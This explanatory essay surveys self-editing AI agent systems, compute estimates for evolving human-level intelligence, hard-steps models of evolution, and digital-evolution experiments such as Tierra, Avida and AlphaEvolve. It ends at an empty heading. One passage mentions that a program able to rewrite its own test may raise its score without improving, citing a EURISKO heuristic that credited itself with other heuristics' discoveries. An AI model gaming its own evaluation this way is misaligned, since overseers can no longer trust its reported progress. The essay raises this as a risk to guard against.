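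Wang and colleagues then ran 8,000 evaluations on the full set of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, starting from a stronger agent. Its score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the gain was smaller, from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a scaffold designed by people, scored 39.6% on those tasks with the same language model. Wang and colleagues call the result "human-level", by which they mean that the program matched human designers of scaffolds, not human programmers.

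### Letting the agent change how it improves

A programming agent practises on tasks much like improving itself, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that an agent that writes poetry would not get any better at editing code by writing better poems. They also identify a bottleneck in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a fixed procedure to decide what each agent should improve next.

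A hyperagent is a single editable program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent, which has access to the archive and earlier test results, changes the program. Because the meta agent is part of the program, it can also rewrite itself, which brings the design closer to a seed AI than the earlier systems.

The hyperagents improved about as much on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although they were not designed specifically for programming. They also got better at predicting which research papers would be accepted and at designing rewards for training robots. Their changes to their own improvement procedure included a lasting memory and a way to track performance.

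In the most informative experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics and set them to produce agents for grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The hyperagents were still effective at producing better graders, and nearly all of this advantage came from the transferred meta agent rather than the task agent. Skill at reviewing papers could not explain the result, so the system had learned something about how to improve agents.

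The researchers write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement." The language models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed. In preliminary experiments the system could also change that rule, but not the evaluation procedure. Keeping the evaluation procedure fixed has an advantage, since a program that can rewrite its own test may raise its score without improving, much as one EURISKO heuristic recorded itself as the source of other heuristics' discoveries.

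### Sharing experience between agents

In the systems above, an agent normally builds on what it inherits from its own ancestors, so a useful tool found in one branch of the archive may never reach another. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets two parents at a time share their past edits, records of their work and test results, which each then uses to edit itself. The system picks parents that score well, with a mild preference for those that solve different tasks from the rest.

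Weng and colleagues report that their best group-evolved agent reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, starting from 20.0%, while their version of the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 56.7% with the same number of agents. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. The best group-evolved agent had acquired eight of the nine useful tools that appeared during the search, compared with five for the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent.

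These results overstate how much the agents improved themselves, because the researchers replaced the language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through each run. The rise from 20.0% to 71.0% therefore reflects both a better scaffold and a better model. The comparison between the two methods is fairer because both changed models on the same schedule, but the two agents may have been tested on different sets of tasks. A score of 56.7% matches 34 tasks out of 60 and is impossible in a single pass over 500 tasks, while 71.0% is possible with 500 tasks but not with 60.

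Another experiment measured how quickly agents could fix a bug that researchers had planted in the agents' code. Group-evolving agents needed 1.4 iterations on average, compared with five for agents working alone. The faulty agent in the group could learn from a working partner, so the result mainly confirms that sharing helps when another agent already has the solution.

### The limit set by a fixed model

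All four systems change the scaffold but not the language model's weights, so how much they can improve depends on how much a better scaffold can raise the same model's performance.

In a rough comparison from the large run of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, switching to a model that other people had trained raised the score more than the whole search did. Self-editing over 8,000 evaluations added 5.3 points on tasks that the search had not used. Wang and colleagues then replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 without changing the scaffold, and the score rose by another 7.7 points, from 40.1% to 47.8%.

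The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on SWE-bench Verified show the opposite pattern at an earlier stage. The original agent did no better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, perhaps because its scaffold was too crude to make use of the newer model's abilities, while the evolved agent did improve with the newer model. On Polyglot, however, even the original agent scored higher with the newer model, rising from 32.0% to 35.6%. Improving a poor scaffold can therefore bring large gains on some tasks, but once a scaffold is about as good as those human engineers build, the model may matter more.

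Self-editing also has a theoretical limit. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the language model, the code repositories and the test feedback as fixed resources. If a program can use these resources in a computable way, then one unchanging program with the same access can simulate the entire self-editing process, including the growth of the archive. Self-editing therefore adds nothing to what is computable in principle. This limit is weak in practice because it ignores time and cost. A program that solves a problem in an hour is far more useful than one that would take a thousand years to compute the same answer.

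A scaffold can raise a fixed model's score by dividing a hard task into steps the model can manage, checking each step and trying again after a failure. But the model, or some other tool, must still produce a correct step at some point and recognise it as correct. Self-editing has the same weakness, because a model that fails to find the faults in a program may also fail to find those in its own scaffold.

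To remove this limit, the system would have to change the model's weights. According to Ren and colleagues, improvements to the model are slower but can consolidate gains across many tasks, while improvements to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to undo. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper notes that an agent could in principle rewrite its own training script, but does not attempt this because training a large language model takes so much computing.

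Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) do something similar on a smaller scale in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, applying the hyperagent idea to optimisation algorithms controlled by neural networks. One agent edits its own instructions and those of a second agent, which edits the algorithm's code, including the procedure for training its network. The system reportedly outperforms human-designed methods on three kinds of optimisation problem. The network being trained does none of the editing, and the language model that does, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stays the same throughout.

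### How close this comes to a seed AI

Nobody knows where these systems would stop improving. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run of the Darwin Gödel Machine would bring further gains, and the later experiments also ended after a set number of evaluations or iterations. Benchmark scores would not show much acceleration, because they cannot exceed 100%. An agent that has reached 88.3% on Polyglot can gain at most 11.7 more points, however fast it is getting better at improving itself.

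Some evidence suggests that agents become better at making improvements as their task scores rise. The Darwin Gödel Machine did better when improved agents made the edits, and the evolved meta agents remained useful in a new field. But Wang and colleagues found that task scores predict later improvement poorly, and Weng and colleagues did not separately measure the ability to make improvements. These experiments show that r in the growth model is probably above zero for scaffolds, but not that it is close to 1.

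The experiments also combine the two routes to advanced AI. As in artificial evolution, the process produces variants and selects among them by testing, but here the program edits itself and a language model guides the edits rather than leaving them to chance. The model reads the record of a failure, suggests a cause and proposes a fix, a job that Turing gave to the human experimenter in his plan for a child machine.

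Unlike the program Yudkowsky had in mind, these programs get most of their intelligence from a language model whose inner workings they neither understand nor change. But they support his view that self-improvement must start with a capable AI.

Researchers also made most of the larger changes to the method of improvement, such as judging agents by their descendants, letting agents share experience and making the meta agent editable. A full seed AI would have to make such changes itself.

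## How much computing and luck natural evolution needed

Recent self-editing programs get most of their ability from language models that people had already trained. Natural evolution produced human minds without such a starting point, so some people hope to repeat its success on a computer. But evolution took billions of years across a whole planet, and its success may also have depended on extraordinary luck.

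### The cost of a billion years of brains

Estimates of computing give total amounts in FLOP (arithmetic operations) and rates in FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second).

Shulman and Bostrom based their estimate on neurons. Microbes far outnumber animals, but they have no nervous systems, and nervous systems are less than a billion years old. Counting neurons rather than animals makes sense because a computer has to run an evolving mind to score it.

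1. The world contains about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had 10⁵ neurons, like a fruit fly, they would have 10²⁴ in all. This is deliberately generous, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand.
2. Other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, might raise the total tenfold, to 10²⁵.
3. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOPS. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million, and a model that divides the neuron into many compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more again. Simulating neurons in groups could instead cost 100 to 1,000 times less than the very simple model, or as little as 1 FLOPS per neuron.
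4. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than life did.

A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, which converts the rates into totals.

| Neuron model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in groups | 1 | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
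| Many compartments | about 10¹⁰ | 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The high end follows from their inputs, but the low end should be 10³⁴. They may have twice subtracted the saving from grouping neurons.

The correction helps Shulman and Bostrom's case. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were gaining a power of ten every 6.7 years. A century at that pace adds fifteen powers of ten, which would take the supercomputer almost exactly to 10³¹ FLOPS, the figure they printed. Their claim that a century would not be enough is therefore doubtful for that figure, but it is true of the corrected one, which would take about 120 years to reach.

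Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate. She compared the computing needed to train transformative AI with six biological quantities, or "anchors". Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* defines the evolution anchor as all the computing performed over evolution since the first neurons. Cotra multiplied about 10²⁵ FLOPS by 10¹⁶ seconds (roughly 300 million years) and got 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. She meant the anchor as an upper bound, but if there were 10²⁵ neurons, it includes only one operation per second for each neuron.

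Outside analysts estimate that the largest AI training runs of 2025 used a few times 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's anchor is between 14 and 15 orders of magnitude larger, and the estimate based on the most detailed neuron model is about 25 orders of magnitude larger.

In *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?* (Robohub, 2014), the roboticist Alan Winfield estimated that simulating and testing one candidate with a brain as complex as ours might take 0.1 exajoules of energy. He multiplied this by a million to allow for populations, generations, co-evolving species and failed runs. The result, 100,000 exajoules, was about 200 years of human energy use at the 2010 rate.

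Both inputs to Winfield's estimate look wrong today. His figure of 0.1 exajoules per candidate is about 100,000 times too high by current estimates. AI chips now perform roughly 10¹² operations per joule, so that much energy would supply 10²⁹ FLOP, while a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty years by Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOPS. His figure of a million evaluations, which he himself called very optimistic, is far too low for a search on nature's scale. At the same chip efficiency, a search requiring 10⁴¹ FLOP would use as much energy as the world would in nearly 190 million years at its 2010 rate.

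### What engineers could leave out

Engineers would not have to repeat everything evolution did, because much of it had nothing to do with intelligence. They could also set a series of tests that gradually get harder, so that the search does not get stuck where natural evolution might have.

The largest saving in computation may come from shorter tests. The estimate includes the activity of every neuron in every animal for its whole life, although most of what an insect does in a day reveals nothing about its capacity for reasoning. A short test might compare two candidates with a tiny fraction of the computation. Shulman and Bostrom thought that all such savings together could come to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but that no one knew how much. A saving of 5 would still leave Cotra's anchor more than nine orders of magnitude above the training runs of 2025, while a saving of 25 would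 eliminate the gap.

The total also depends on which animals are counted. Insects supply nearly all the neurons in the estimate, but they were not our ancestors. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in total, or less than one ten-millionth of the world's neurons. Simulating that many neurons for the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees would take at most about 2 × 10³² FLOP at the lowest rate of computing per neuron. This is less than a million times the computing used in a 2025 training run. But such a search would have to start with an ape's brain, which nobody knows how to specify in a simulation.

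Engineers can also train a network instead of evolving its abilities. Cotra's median estimates of the computing needed to train a network about as powerful as a brain with existing methods range from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how long the network must act before it gets useful feedback. Even the highest is a thousandth of her evolution anchor. The largest training runs already use more computing than a brain does in thirty years, but a newborn's brain has a design that evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

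### The cost of a world to live in

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objected that Cotra had counted only the computation done by neurons. Animals evolved in a complex environment, which a computer would also have to simulate. He was unsure how large the error was but thought it could be many powers of ten. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists two estimates of the computation needed to simulate the whole Earth. Ege Erdil's, based on thermodynamics, is 10⁴⁵ FLOP. The other, which assumes simulating every molecule, is 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

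A commenter on *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor”* doubted that the environment needs so much detail, and imagined AI playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time. If simulating the environment took as much computing as simulating the brains, the total would only double. Dividing Cotra's 10²⁵ FLOPS among 10¹⁹ animals would give each a million operations per second for its environment. That is plenty for a simple game but far too little for realistic wind, water and soil. Sempere's objection therefore matters only if intelligence needs realistic physics to evolve.

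Ahuja and Schmidt, who compiled the list of criticisms in 2023, also proposed an upper bound based on energy. They estimated how much energy the Earth had received from the Sun and converted it into FLOP at the efficiency of the human brain or the whole human body, which gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ respectively. They presented this as an unpolished draft, and the figures look far too low. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOPS uses about 20 watts. At that efficiency, the sunlight that reaches the Earth in 10¹⁶ seconds could power nearly 10⁴⁷ FLOP, so their figures must leave out almost all of that sunlight or assume a much less efficient brain.

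A bound of this kind limits how much computing living things could have done, but it would not answer Sempere's objection in any case, because a computer may need far more energy to simulate a wave than the wave contains.

### A success that every observer would see

All these figures hold only if one run of evolution is enough. In the Non-hard Intelligence scenario, most runs would succeed. In the Hard Intelligence scenario, where only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces minds like ours, engineers would need about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ runs. Reducing the computation by a factor of 10²⁵ would then make no practical difference.

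In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. Both evolved on Earth. For sonar, this suggests that it is not extremely hard to evolve, because if it almost never evolved, we would not expect to find bats using it. The same reasoning is unreliable for intelligence, because anyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it already has. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can be examined only in places where observers have appeared.

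Whether our existence is no evidence at all depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which philosophers dispute. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with an example called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows these rules, and you learn that your room number is no higher than 10. Shulman and Bostrom ask how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

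Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which here includes everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% are. Once you learn that you are in one of those ten rooms, the probability of heads is therefore 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101.

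Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you look at your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely. Finding yourself in a low-numbered room is a hundred times as likely under heads as under tails. The two factors cancel, so the probability of heads is one half.

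Under the first assumption, the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not change the relative probabilities of Hard and Non-hard Intelligence. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them live on planets where intelligence evolved, whichever scenario is true. Traits that our own ancestors did not need, such as sonar, can still count as evidence of how easily they evolve. If you think it equally likely that sonar exists on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours, finding it here makes the second possibility a hundred times as likely as the first. Similarly, the intelligence of octopuses and crows, which evolved separately from ours, suggests that evolving their level of intelligence is not extremely hard for animals that already have neurons.

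The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours Non-hard Intelligence, because 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets produce observers like us under that hypothesis. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, Non-hard Intelligence would still be favoured by 10⁹⁷⁶ to one.

Another of Shulman's examples shows why people find the assumption attractive. A radio show tosses a coin and calls one number from the telephone directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails, so someone who gets a call should suspect tails. But the people in the directory exist before the coin lands, so it is doubtful that coming into existence is like receiving a call.

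The assumption should also arouse suspicion because it can outweigh almost any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone who accepts it, and who sees even the slightest chance that infinitely many observers like us exist, must become certain that they do.

Even the Self-Indication Assumption does not favour the easiest possible evolution. If intelligence arose quickly and often, few observers would find themselves on an old planet in a galaxy with no sign of other civilisations, as we do. Simulated people may also count as observers. If an advanced civilisation ran enormous numbers of them, the number of observers would depend more on computing resources than on how many planets evolve minds. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could then be some powers of ten rarer than once per solar system. Each power of ten would multiply by ten the number of runs needed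 to evolve intelligence on a computer.

### Hard steps and locks

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter looked for evidence in the timing of human evolution. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out his argument, which compares three lengths of time: the average time evolution would need to produce observers like us if conditions stayed favourable indefinitely, the time it took on Earth, and the time for which the Earth can support life.

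1. Biology determines how long evolution needs, while the Sun determines how long the Earth stays habitable. There is no reason to expect the two times to be close, so one is probably much longer than the other.
2. If evolution usually needs far less time than a planet offers, observers should find themselves on a young planet.
3. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and Carter put its habitable lifetime at about 10 billion. We did not arrive early.
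4. Evolution therefore probably needs far longer than the Earth offers. Nearly all planets like ours never produce observers, and we live on one of the exceptions.

Carter attributed the rarity to a small number of hard steps. His later article, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines a hard step as one that is unlikely to happen in the time available. Easy steps happen soon after they become possible, so they hardly affect the timing.

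Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by Robin Hanson in which someone picks five locks by trial and error, one after another. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. With unlimited time, the time spent on each lock is a good guide to its difficulty. But suppose each person has only an hour for all five, and we hear only about those who succeed. One of them might take 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks still stand out, but the three hard ones take about the same time. Even if one of the hard locks normally took a million years, those who succeeded would still average 0.2 or 0.3 hours on it.

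A very unlikely event is about equally likely to happen at any moment in the time available. On the rare planets where all n hard steps happen, their dates therefore fall like random points on a line. Such points divide the line into n + 1 parts of equal average length. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average date of step m as m/(n + 1) of the habitable period. The time left after the last step should be about as long as the average gap between steps.

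We can roughly estimate the number of hard steps from how far through the Earth's habitable period we arrived, if our arrival was the last step. Carter put the habitable period at 10 billion years, so we arrived 45% of the way through, which fits one hard step best. Later work on the Earth's climate shortened the period to 5 or 6 billion years. On that estimate, we arrived more than three-quarters of the way through, which fits three to six hard steps best.

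If n hard steps are all completed within the available time, the chance that they are completed in the first 80% of it is 0.8ⁿ. For seven steps this is 21%, as Hanson calculated. For twenty steps it is about 1%, and for a hundred it is 2 in 10 billion. So if the model is right, our evolution did not depend on hundreds of separate, extremely improbable events.

Evolution also probably took no more than one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. With seven hard steps, the average gap would be about 700 million years, and the chance that the last two fall so close together is under 1%. Shulman concludes from such reasoning that if the hard steps came early, AI with the abilities of a mouse or a chimpanzee might appear only shortly before AI with ours.

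However, the dates cannot show how hard a hard step is. A step that takes ten billion years on average leaves the same record as one that takes 10¹⁰⁰ years, because we see only the successes. The timing evidence therefore rules out versions of Hard Intelligence with many hard steps, but not a version with a single step that succeeds on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Shulman and Bostrom point out another way in which the dates of evolutionary events could fail to reveal luck. If nervous systems evolve easily, but most kinds cannot develop into a brain like ours and the first kind to appear takes over the available niches, then most planets would reach a dead end early. The few that happened to start with a good design would still have an ordinary-looking evolutionary history.

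### Whether the Earth was simply not ready

Mills and colleagues think that the evolution of humans was delayed, contrary to the assumption in step 2 of Carter's argument. Carter had written that it was hard to think of a reason for a long delay. They reply that Earth scientists can easily think of one, because the planet was unfit for humans for most of its history.

The 2025 journal version of *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* uses oxygen as its main example of a condition that may have delayed the evolution of intelligent life. Judging by the highest-altitude settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of the present oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so there has been enough oxygen for people during only about the last 9% of the Earth's history. Open fires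 need almost 88% of the present level. Complex cells and animals also need oxygen, though much less. If intelligent life could not evolve until these conditions were met, we would expect to find ourselves on an old Earth even if every evolutionary step was likely.

Mills and colleagues also question the usual practice of treating a step as hard because it happened only once, since a likely event can still appear unique. They consider five popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*.

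The first origin of life may have prevented a second. Early life may have eaten or outcompeted any life that arose later, and the oxygen it eventually released destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun.

The other reason is that the evidence disappears. Biologists long believed that a complex cell had turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found an amoeba whose ancestors had done much the same with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of its kind are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If a group that small had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know it had existed.

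The five candidates are spaced fairly evenly, at intervals averaging 0.84 billion years, as Carter's model predicts. This supports the model less than it seems to, because the predicted dates vary widely around their averages and many other patterns would have fitted too. Researchers have also used even spacing as a criterion for choosing candidates, and eight published lists range from two to ten steps.

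Watson accepts that the planet caused delays but still defends the model. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen appeared about half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air, because the early Earth kept absorbing it. More than a billion years also passed between the first complex cells and the first large animals. If such delays took up 1.5 billion of the 4.5 billion years before us, and the Earth stays habitable for 5.5 billion years in all, the hard steps took 3 billion of the 4 billion years available to them. That is three-quarters, which fits three steps. Watson concludes that there were two or three.

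Mills and colleagues claim to offer a testable alternative to Carter's argument, not a refutation of it. Their account still requires some luck, but at different points. The oxygen came from photosynthesis, and if that was itself a hard step, most planets would never get oxygen. They must also treat it as a coincidence that the preparations took most of the time available, when they might have taken a tenth of it or ten times as long.

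Watson predicts that telescopes may find planets with atmospheres like the early Earth's, before oxygen built up, but probably none with atmospheres like today's. If oxygen-rich atmospheres turned out to be common on planets with life, the case for at least one of his hard steps would fail.

### What is left of the evolutionary argument

The argument from evolutionary algorithms does not justify predicting that computers will soon be able to breed a human-level mind. That would require reducing the computation by at least fourteen orders of magnitude, even using the lowest estimate for simulating neurons, and nobody has shown how to do this. It would also require a demanding environment that takes little computation to simulate, and an evolutionary process that usually succeeds. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists an estimate, also by Erdil, that selection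 effects could increase the computation needed by up to six orders of magnitude, and the timing evidence does not rule out a far larger increase. It is still plausible that people could evolve parts of a mind after building or training the rest.

The argument from problem difficulty is stronger because it does not require anyone to repeat evolution. It depends on which steps needed luck as well as on how much luck evolution needed overall. If the hard steps were the origin of life, photosynthesis and the complex cell, they present no obstacle to engineers, who already have computers. Luck would matter to engineers if evolution needed it to produce the first neurons, an early brain plan that happened to scale well, or the last step from clever animals to people. Shulman's review of the evidence leaves each of these possibilities open.

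Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the evolutionary record gives moderate support to the premise that evolving intelligence was not extremely hard once animals had nervous systems. The Self-Indication Assumption supports this premise almost regardless of the record. Neither assumption supports the argument's other contested premise, that engineers can solve any problem that evolution solved without great luck. Evidence for that premise has to come from what engineers have built.

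## What evolution inside computers has produced

Researchers have evolved programs in small digital worlds for decades, although nobody can yet simulate the history of life on a computer. Their experiments show what variation and selection can produce from a simple start, and how soon the process stops producing anything new.

### Tierra's parasites

In most evolutionary algorithms, a person writes the fitness function and the computer copies the candidates that score highest. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) argued that such a search can never be as creative as natural selection, because the candidates can succeed only in ways the designer has provided for. Ray, an ecologist, built a virtual computer called Tierra that has no fitness function beyond the programs' success at copying themselves. The programs compete for processor time and for memory, which held 60,000 instructions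 in most of his runs. Copying sometimes introduces errors, and programs that copy themselves faster tend to leave more descendants.

Almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it, so Ray designed a language that tolerates such changes better. It has only 32 instructions and uses no numerical addresses. To jump to another piece of code, a program gives a short pattern, and the processor searches nearby for the matching one. The match may lie inside a neighbouring program, whose code the first program can run but not overwrite.

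Ray wrote a single ancestor program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself, and its descendants evolved in ways he had not planned. Some became parasites, which had lost the copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Hosts then evolved immunity, some parasites evolved ways around it, and hyper-parasites appeared that took processor time from the parasites.

Much of the evolution, however, produced programs that did the same job with less code. According to Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, the smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. Larger programs also appeared, including one of more than 23,000 instructions, but some of the larger sizes quickly died out. Ray described the programs' evolution as open-ended but conceded that it fell far short of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms he hoped to reproduce.

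### Avida's stepping stones

Avida is a similar world that also gives programs extra processor time as a reward for doing calculations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to test how a complex ability evolves. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program, in which 15 instructions did the copying and the rest did nothing.

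A program could earn rewards for computing any of nine logic functions, which compare two 32-bit strings. The hardest, EQU, outputs a one wherever the strings agree and a zero elsewhere. The only logic instruction available was "nand", which outputs zero when both inputs are one and one otherwise. EQU needs at least five nands, plus instructions that move data, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. The reward doubled with each additional nand a function needed, so the two simplest functions doubled a program's rate of energy intake and EQU multiplied it by 32.

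| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tested an average of about 21 million variants, compared with about 12 million for those rewarded for everything, so they did not fail for lack of trials. None of the fifty succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. The middle row shows that no particular simpler function was essential, since populations could reach EQU by other paths.

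Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step, in a program of 60 instructions, and depended on 35 of them. Simpler functions already used 22 of those 35. The step just before EQU had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. A search that rejected every drop in fitness would have missed this path. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps low-scoring agents in its archive for the same reason.

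The researchers anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate steps, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps. This is a good reply for biology, but someone who wants to evolve a mind must supply the steps or build an environment that supplies them. Counting the nand operations a logic function needs gives a measure of its difficulty, but nobody has a comparable scale for the abilities that lead to general intelligence.

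Other organisms can supply some of the steps toward a complex function. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues removed the extra rewards for harder functions and added parasites to half the populations. A host had to perform at least one function to obtain resources, but a parasite that performed the same function could infect it and take 80% of its processor time. The logic function EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

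Parasites that could perform four or five functions kept hosts from returning to old functions, so hosts had to find new ones, which were usually harder. When Zaman and colleagues stopped the parasites from evolving halfway through, hosts became less complex than they did under continued coevolution. Hosts also became less complex when the parasite population replayed changes from an earlier run, so the added complexity depended on parasites responding to their current hosts.

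### Why digital worlds run out of novelty

Even with parasites, Avida's hosts can evolve only nine functions. The lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced performed all nine by its 306th step, after which Avida had no new calculations to reward. In Tierra, a program can gain by copying itself more efficiently or exploiting its neighbours, but by little else. Extra code also takes time to copy, so selection removes it unless its benefits soon outweigh the delay.

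A world that never ran out in this way would be open-ended. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises four conditions that Soros and Stanley proposed in 2014 as necessary for this. Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce. New individuals must create new ways of meeting it. Individuals must decide how to interact with the world, and their representation must not limit how complex they can become. Avida's parasites help meet the second condition, but the fixed list of functions limits how much they can help.

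Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of items and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, and let E denote the expected value. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

1. It is novel. For every t and every T > t, some later item T′ has E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict always lies further ahead.
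2. It is learnable. Whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history makes any given future item easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the first condition because, once the observer has learned the statistics of the static, later static is no harder to predict than static that comes sooner. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated random channels, it fails the second condition because seeing past channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

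The definition still covers systems that nobody would call inventive. One example is a counter that moves one step left or right at each coin toss. The best prediction of its future position is its present one, and the expected squared error is T − t. The error grows with distance into the future and shrinks as the observer sees more, so the counter meets both conditions forever. Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose an error measure that covers only the features worth learning about. An observer who does not care where the counter goes would then not count it as open-ended. But the definition then leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is deciding what is worth learning.

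No experiment can run forever, so researchers can only measure how long novelty lasts. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a network to earn more reward. AdA practised on tasks drawn from 25 billion variants in a simulated 3D world, and its new abilities began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended for human observers, but only within Go.

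POET, the system in Clune's proposal that evolves obstacle courses along with the robots that cross them, was meant to sustain novelty by creating new problems. Hughes and colleagues report that moving robots between courses eventually enabled some to cross courses that direct training could not solve. The code that describes a course allows more variety than a fixed list of tasks would, but it still allows only certain kinds of terrain. Once the robots can cross all of them, POET can't produce new challenges.

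### Language models as the source of variation

Ray made random mutation workable by designing a programming language that tolerates it. Evolution can work on ordinary code when a language model proposes the changes, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Language models can also judge whether a result looks interesting, because they have learned from human writing what interests people. Hughes and colleagues therefore regard them as what has been missing for open-endedness across many fields.

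The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve from Google DeepMind, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced. It works as follows.

1. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs any candidate and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be crude.
2. The system picks a parent from its database, along with other earlier programs to serve as inspiration. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, to which the user can add equations or research papers.
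3. A language model proposes changes to particular passages of the parent. The system used two models, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash for many ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
4. The system applies the changes and runs the resulting child through the evaluator, starting with easy tests to eliminate faulty programs cheaply. Evaluating one candidate can take around 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines.
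5. The child and its scores go into the database. To preserve variety, the database borrows from two older methods, one that keeps the best candidate of each kind and one that lets separate populations evolve side by side. The system returns to step 2.

FunSearch, a DeepMind system that preceded AlphaEvolve, evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code and needs only thousands of samples.

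For mathematical problems, the evolved program is usually a method of searching for the answer instead of the answer itself. The program might have 1,000 seconds to improve on the best construction found so far. One slow, compute-intensive call to a language model can therefore produce a program that searches millions of possibilities with little compute. Early in a run, selection favours programs that make large gains from a poor start, and later it favours those that refine a good solution.

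### What AlphaEvolve found

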